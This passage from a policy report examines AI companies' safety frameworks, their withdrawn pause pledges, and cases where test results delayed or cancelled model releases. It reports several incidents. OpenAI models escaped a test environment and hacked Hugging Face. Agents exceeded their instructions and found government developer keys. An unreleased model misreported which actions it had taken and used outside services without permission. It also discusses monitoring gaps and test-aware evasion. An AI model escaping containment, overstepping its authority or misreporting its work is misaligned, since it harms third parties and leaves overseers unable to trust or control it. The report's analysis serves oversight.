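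A company's choice of baseline can have a similar effect. If it compares its model with everything people can already use, each dangerous model that a rival releases makes the next one look less harmful. Several companies have guarded against this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind makes the comparison with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That wording could let Meta discount a danger that rivals' models already pose, unless it leaves those models out of the comparison.

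### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited both development and release according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. The framework also set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the process, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it, has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may release it after sufficiently reducing the risk. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

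This change was smaller than it sounds. The 2023 rule applied to a model's risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. Under the new version, OpenAI judges separately what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic who writes as ailabwatch found this clearer and welcomed the attention to the risk that AI used inside OpenAI might act against the company. But the critic also pointed out that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, which makes "sufficiently" a weak requirement.

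OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the dangers it tests for under its Preparedness Framework. It would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations. OpenAI explained the rewrite in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over AI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

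### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models it uses internally. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can stop a release without executives' agreement.

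In its 2025 framework, Meta made an unusually direct promise to stop development if a model reached critical risk and the company could not reduce that risk. xAI's framework depends more on test scores, but the company described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested for | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement; manipulation dropped in 2025 | Weapons, hacking, AI research; manipulation and misalignment added | Hacking, biology and chemistry; provisions on loss of control by mid-2026 | Malicious use and loss of control |
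| Rules on when to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found by METR |
| Threshold for action | "High" and "Critical" abilities | Critical capability levels | AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Scores on chosen tests |
| Promise to stop | No release, or at "Critical" no development, without safeguards; exception for rivals' releases | Conditions for halting development and release, since weakened | Stop development if critical risk remains, since weakened | A condition for halting release but none for development |
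| Who may override or check | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who can halt a release independently | No auditing mechanism for the framework | No procedure linking thresholds to release |

### The withdrawal of pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger. Some had made those promises depend on competitors. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

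The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but Anthropic's own documents confirm its finding about the company. As recently as December 2025, METR found conditions for halting both development and release in all four companies' frameworks. But METR was recording whether a framework had such a condition, so one with a broad exception would have counted.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing AI development. None offered to go first, and the institute noted that each wanted other companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

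Version 3 of Anthropic's framework is also hard to reconcile with the company's promise at Seoul to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. The Seoul text lets companies change course if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But a promise gives the public little protection if a company can withdraw it by giving an explanation when keeping it becomes expensive.

### The companies' reasons

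Anthropic has given the fullest defence of its changes. Its announcement of version 3.0 said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

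An ambiguous threshold is a poor basis for a pause, because a company that stopped would bear the consequences alone and could not show governments or rivals that they should stop too. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but it found American politics turning towards competitiveness and growth.

A pause by one company might also make the world less safe. If the most careful developer stops, it loses influence and the means to study the most advanced models, and the least careful developers set the pace. Some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need may also be beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

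Anthropic said it could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but it chose to admit the problem instead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, agreed that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. It also raised the worry that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

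Some of these arguments, though serious, were already available in 2023. Anthropic knew then that rivals might be careless, and it rejected that as an excuse because it feared a "race to the bottom". By 2026 the feared situation had, in Anthropic's words, "not yet arisen", but the company thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had changed its forecast of how others would behave and its view of what one company could achieve.

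### What became stronger

Several of the additions make it easier for outsiders and employees to see what a company is doing:

- Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which can cover models that it only uses internally. It must disclose where it has redacted them and report safety goals it failed to meet.
- An outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.
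- If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison publicly and describe what it has done to seek regulation.
- About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. This check does not cover whether the procedures worked.
- OpenAI requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of model.

Anthropic also publishes non-binding goals. One was to build an internal system that found at least as many ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This testing was useful, and it did not depend on a threat to halt any of the company's work. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach, and judged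 the result itself.

### Learning or retreat

If the companies were mainly learning, their changes should follow from what they had found out about testing, whereas if they were retreating from their commitments, they should have loosened rules just before those rules required them to do something expensive. Six changes happened close enough to a relevant event to be compared with these two explanations.

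| Change | What was happening |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic doubles its testing interval | It had recently missed the old deadline by three days |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define level 4 tests before building level 3 models | It applied level 3 safeguards for the first time within two months |
| April 2025: OpenAI allows "High" models with safeguards and adds its competitor clause | It was about to release o3, which it described as close to "High" in biology |
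| May 2025: Anthropic stops requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | That security standard came into force later in the month |
| February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its unilateral promise to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had said that one of its AI research thresholds was getting hard to rule out |
| July 2026: Anthropic revises its automated research threshold | METR later judged that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI research |

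The pattern looks bad for the companies, but a company learning in good faith might also produce much of it. Companies discover that a threshold is vague only when a model comes close to it, which is also when the rule starts to cost them money. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted that OpenAI rewrote its framework right before releasing o3. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI's public position was that o3 had not reached the "High" level.

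The stated reason, better knowledge of testing, does explain most of the October 2024 revisions. Anthropic had tried the three-month schedule, found that it led to rushed work, and admitted its lapses. The sixfold margin had no sound method behind it, so little was lost when Anthropic removed it.

The same explanation works less well for the March 2025 change. Anthropic had promised to define level 4 in advance so that it would never have to invent rules for a model it had already built. It dropped the promise when it was about to apply, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. It described some of the abilities that would require level 4, but in May it still left the safeguards for a future update.

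The narrower security standard is harder to judge. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that terrorists were more likely to get help from a dangerous model by tricking it than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one. But the company made the change within weeks of having to meet the standard, and it did not cite an incident or a test as a reason.

Anthropic weakened its commitments when it withdrew the pause pledge, but it was not about to have to pause. Although it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old policy's research threshold, that threshold required level 3 security and a written argument about risk, both within its reach. The next thresholds up would have required protection against theft by states, and Anthropic openly said that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Vague thresholds justified writing better ones,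 but did not by themselves justify dropping the promise to pause. The 2023 policy already required Anthropic to respond to faulty tests by pausing and publishing a correction before it continued.

The earlier policy affected Anthropic's conduct while it lasted. Anthropic says that it built its filters against chemical and biological weapons partly to meet the level 3 standard, and it kept them. A person who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to make companies hurry with their safeguards. The promise worked when Anthropic could keep it by doing more engineering, but the company withdrew it before having to choose between stopping and breaking it.

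The theory of moral entrapment would have predicted serious consequences for Anthropic after this change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, said the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected to it, but still gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the best grade of any company. Rivals were poorly placed to shame Anthropic for abandoning the promise because they had weakened it too.

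Nine months after the rewrite, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wanted to slow it down. Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models alongside the essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause shows that a company can hold back models without having promised to, but the 2023 pledge was meant for occasions when its leaders would rather continue.

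## Whether test results changed development and release decisions

A delayed launch costs a developer sales and gives rivals time to catch up, so it is harder to fake than a policy document. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back or limited what customers could do with them. The clearest case came in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had dangerous hacking abilities and applied a rule it had written in advance. The other decisions are less closely linked to a test, a published rule, or both.

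| Decision | What prompted it | Rule behind it | Main cost | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests no longer clearly ruled out help for amateurs building weapons | Level 3 of its safety framework | Engineering work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model found and exploited unknown software flaws | No matching threshold | Sales to the general public | Anthropic |
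| OpenAI delays and limits Astra, August to September 2026 | Hacking tests | "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework | Delayed research; fewer features for security customers | OpenAI; a White House official confirmed the delay |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and more unauthorized actions in tests | An internal standard | A launch planned for October | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
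| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | No particular test result or incident | A new internal standard | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff moved | Anthropic's chief executive |

### Two early decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, even though the test results were unclear. The company's framework required staff to show that the model was safely below the threshold for biological weapons, and they could not. The same results would not have triggered the safeguards if the framework had required proof of danger.

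Following the rule burdened Anthropic less than a long delay would have, because it had already built the filters and had narrowed the security standard for level 3 earlier that month.

Anthropic gave up more by restricting access to Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic did not release a successor to the public until June 2026. That model, Fable 5, had more safeguards, and the US government suspended it within days.

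No published rule seems to have required the restriction. Even the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking. The company's leaders apparently saw what the model could do and decided not to sell it widely. The decision cost the company revenue, although news that a model is too capable for general sale may attract customers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of the test environment during a safety evaluation, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Safety tests are meant to prevent this kind of harm, but it happened during one, ExploitGym, in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks.

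Tests of dangerous abilities always carry some risk of this, because a model with its safeguards off can be more dangerous than the version customers get. OpenAI later concluded from its own retrospective tests that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI had also left gaps in its monitoring. It had not monitored every run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, namely internal use of its most advanced models and its most advanced training runs. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it noticed this only after the attack.

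In response to the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced the pause in August (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

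Under the new rules, automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

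The evaluation therefore counts as substantive testing, but an outside company paid for the discovery.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data, and in a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they reposted public information elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. As in July, the company paused because of something its models had already done to outsiders' systems, and no test had led it to stop them beforehand.

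### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI was preparing Astra, which was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, for release that summer. Under the company's framework, Astra's hacking ability would be "Critical" if the model could either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

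On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent, and planned to delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The official did not vouch for the test results that led to it.

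OpenAI described its further tests in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

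Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so.

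These tests were much better than a quiz about hacking because they used real software, allowed for the possibility that the model had memorized answers, and measured something close to the harm in question. OpenAI also got a result that indicated danger, which shows that the tests could produce one.

The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while the run was on hold, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its two main reasons for slowing down. Outsiders can't tell whether the test results alone would have led it to slow down. The "Critical" rating cannot have caused the delay, because OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

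OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. This had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

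Under the framework, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards, but it alone decided when they were good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its models' restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

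OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the conduct that led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, though a model that detected the test would also have avoided attacking.

### The model OpenAI did not release

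OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. In tests, though, it was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken than the previous version, which OpenAI had called its "most aligned model to date". It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported both problems in the Wall Street Journal, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

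Beaumont (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain said in a statement the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No published rule defines that bar, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for lying about completed work. The company seems to have compared the new model with its predecessor and decided not to release a model that behaved worse.

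This case is the best evidence that tests of behaviour, as well as tests of dangerous abilities, can stop a release. OpenAI had set a launch date for the model, which was more capable than the one it was selling, but dropped it instead of adding a filter. The company could have described the problems in a system card and launched anyway, as developers have often done with less serious faults.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI, but only to a limited extent. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so customers already had something new. By late 2026 it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Political pressure may have made the decision to cancel easier, since OpenAI had paused training only days earlier and AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after the news broke.

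### Anthropic's delayed training run

Test results had less to do with Anthropic's next decision. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January because it had decided that it first needed better alignment and better protection for its model weights. Amodei wrote that the company had acted "proactively" and not because of any incident, and he did not cite a particular test result.

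Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January shows that a developer may slow down for safety, but not that a bad test result would make it do so. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

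Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was probably a slight underestimate. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. Even three days is only about 7% of the delay to Anthropic's next model.

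The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but it is useful for distinguishing how much a company gives up in a decision from how much the decision postpones the danger. A large sacrifice can still bring little delay. It is evidence of how seriously the company takes safety, but much weaker evidence of how much safer anyone is.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland expected more from this than from the six-week training delay, which happens only once, while the wait would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept up the wait while AI was automating AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*,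 used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless".

Outsiders also have trouble checking that the training delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be better placed to check, provided the company lets them see its training schedule and does not redact what they find.

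### Thresholds without consequences

All five decisions in the table came from two companies. At other developers, an alarming result may not affect development or release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that at xAI "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which in their view made the thresholds effectively non-binding.

If a new xAI model exceeded the limit on one of the company's chosen tests a week before launch, no procedure would require staff to delay it or add safeguards, as far as the reviewers could tell, so executives could release it on time without breaking any rule. xAI might hold the model back anyway, but outsiders would have no written rule to check its decisions against, and worried employees would have none to cite.

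Having a procedure also does not guarantee that test results will affect decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers recommended removing this power. Nothing public suggests that leaders and safety staff disagreed in the Astra case, so it does not show whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement.

### Decisions that outsiders do not see

Companies choose which decisions to announce, and delaying or withholding a model makes better publicity than launching it over the objections of safety staff. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more responsive to tests than they are.

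Suppose a developer gets 20 worrying test results in two years. It delays or changes a model after five of them and announces all five. In the other 15 cases, managers decide the risk is acceptable and release the model as planned. The public sees only the five announced cases, so the developer appears to act on every worrying result when it acted on only a quarter of them.

The bias can also work the other way. If engineers find a problem early and retrain the model before anyone sets a launch date, the company has no delay to announce, so some of the most useful tests may never become public. Even the GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public through the Wall Street Journal. Jain gave the newspaper an interview, so OpenAI was willing to discuss the decision, but it might not otherwise have announced that it had cancelled a model few outsiders knew about.

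Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing. But he argues that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has no real choice, in ways that are hard to see from outside. Examples of sacrifices Anthropic made also don't show how often it declined to make them.

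OpenAI could provide more informative evidence by publishing how many times its Safety Advisory Group advised against a release or asked for more safeguards, and how many times the company's leaders followed the advice. These counts would show whether Astra was typical without revealing technical secrets.

A few insider accounts describe pressure to rush safety tests at OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. Some employees complained about the process, while the company denied cutting corners. The Financial Times report of April 2025 on OpenAI's shortened safety tests described similar pressure. Neither report shows that the company released a model after a test had found it too dangerous, though a rushed test is less likely to detect such danger.

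Employees who know of a worse case may have good reason to keep quiet. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other ways of suppressing dissent undermined it.

Courts can compel companies to produce documents that employees are afraid to share. The institute notes that a growing number of lawsuits allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged suicides. These cases concern harm to individual users rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, and the claims in a complaint are not findings. The lawsuits would be much more useful as evidence about testing if they revealed internal test results together with the messages in which managers decided to launch.

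## Separating the effect of the pledges from law, government pressure and competition

Measuring what the pledges achieved requires knowing what AI developers would have done if no government had asked them to sign. Nobody can observe that, so any estimate depends on a good proxy. Some leading developers were already testing for dangerous abilities before the first pledge, and by 2026 they also faced binding laws, government orders and the aftermath of their own security failures. The pledges probably led several companies to publish safety frameworks, but there is much less evidence that they improved the companies' tests.

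### Testing before July 2023

When OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside red-teaming in the White House commitments of July 2023, they were largely describing work they had already begun. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, according to the model's system card, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at this. The center also tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude.

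Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before it signed the White House commitments. In its paper on the model, Meta reports that more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, took part in red-teaming. Signing cannot have caused that work, though government pressure might have. In May the White House had announced that several developers would open their models to a public red-teaming event that summer.

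Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI took part in the event in August 2023 and signed the White House pledge in September. Wang and colleagues later gave all four credit for outside red-teaming because of that event, so the credited conduct came before the signatures.

### Three ways to estimate what the pledges changed

The simplest comparison is with the same company before it signed. OpenAI's outside testing has become much deeper since GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune that model and never tested the version OpenAI released, whereas some assessors in late 2026 can read the raw reasoning of unreleased models. But other things changed over the same period. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report red-teaming results to the government, a legal duty that came only three months after the first pledge. Britain and the United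 States set up testing institutes starting in November 2023. Models also became far more capable, so even a company that had signed nothing would have had more to test.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which provides a rough check. If the order had been the main reason for outside testing, companies should have cut back afterwards. OpenAI kept giving outsiders early versions of its models, including o3, although METR complained that it had little time for testing. Weaker legal pressure or fiercer competition could explain the tighter schedule.

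Safety frameworks allow a better comparison, because the Seoul pledge set a deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the pledge did not cause those. But five other companies published theirs only in early February 2025, close to the deadline. Customers had no particular reason to want a framework that week, and the European Union's duties for such models did not begin until August. This is the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did, though only by getting them to publish a policy.

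A second approach compares signatories with companies that did not sign. Suppose a signatory commissioned two outside tests in the year before signing and six in the year after, while a similar company that never signed went from one to four. Tests rose by four at the signatory and three at the other company, so signing would account for one extra test. This estimate holds only if both companies would have followed the same trend without the pledge. It is too low if the other company added tests because the signatory did.

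No such pair exists among AI developers. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, so they have almost no record from before the pledges. DeepSeek signed none of the four main pledges, but in December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in a separate industry pledge that covers red-teaming. The gap in scores between early and late signatories of the White House pledge does not isolate the pledge's effect either, because most of the early signatories were already industry leaders.

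The third comparison is between practices that companies pledged and practices they did not. If the pledges drove testing, the pledged practices should have improved more. Protection of model weights was one of the eight White House commitments, yet Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 signatories no credit for it. The White House list did not name deception among the risks to test for, but by 2026 deception and other misbehaviour filled long sections of Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. Researchers' concerns seem to have shaped these tests more than the wording of the pledge did. The comparison is imperfect because companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

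The table below describes the record of seven developers, but it does not prove that a pledge or a law caused any of the testing. The legal column is inferred from each company's size and products, because the state laws do not name the companies they cover.

| Developer | Pledges signed | Main legal duties, December 2026 | Outside testing reported before July 2023 | Outside testing reported since |
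|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White House 2023, Seoul, 2026 accord, Paris | EU and California | More than 50 experts and the Alignment Research Center, on GPT-4 | Government institutes, METR, Apollo; embedded assessors |
| Anthropic | White House 2023, Seoul, 2026 accord, Paris | EU and California | Alignment Research Center, on early Claude models | Government institutes, METR; six METR staff inside the company |
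| Google | White House 2023, Seoul, 2026 accord | EU and California | Little on dangerous abilities | METR's pilot risk assessments |
| Meta | White House 2023, Seoul, 2026 accord | EU and California | Outside vendors, on Llama 2 | METR's pilot risk assessments; more external tests by 2026 |
| xAI | Seoul, 2026 accord | EU and California | New company | Little public evidence |
| Mistral | Seoul, Paris | EU | New company | Little public evidence |
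| DeepSeek | None of these | EU, for models it offers there | New company | Little public evidence, apart from researchers' tests of its released models |

xAI and Mistral signed at Seoul and still have little outside testing on record, so a signature is clearly not enough. The two companies with the most outside testing signed all four pledges, but they had also started before any of them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, met a similar problem when comparing six ways of governing AI. Voluntary commitments were the weakest of the six in design and also covered the most capable systems, so Rost could not tell which of these facts explained their failings.

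### What European law requires

The EU AI Act goes further than the pledges on testing. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among those risks.

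The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that refuse must still obey the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's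 AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is good evidence that the law had an effect that the pledges did not. The company removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework while its Seoul pledge was in force, and covered it again only in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. This does not show how well OpenAI now tests for manipulation.

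Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from "a corporate blog post", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

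### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

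SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. It sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Making promises enforceable could discourage ambitious ones, since a company can avoid being held to a commitment by deleting it. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and no public evidence links the withdrawal to the law.

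The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. California also lacks a routine way to find violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful and describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

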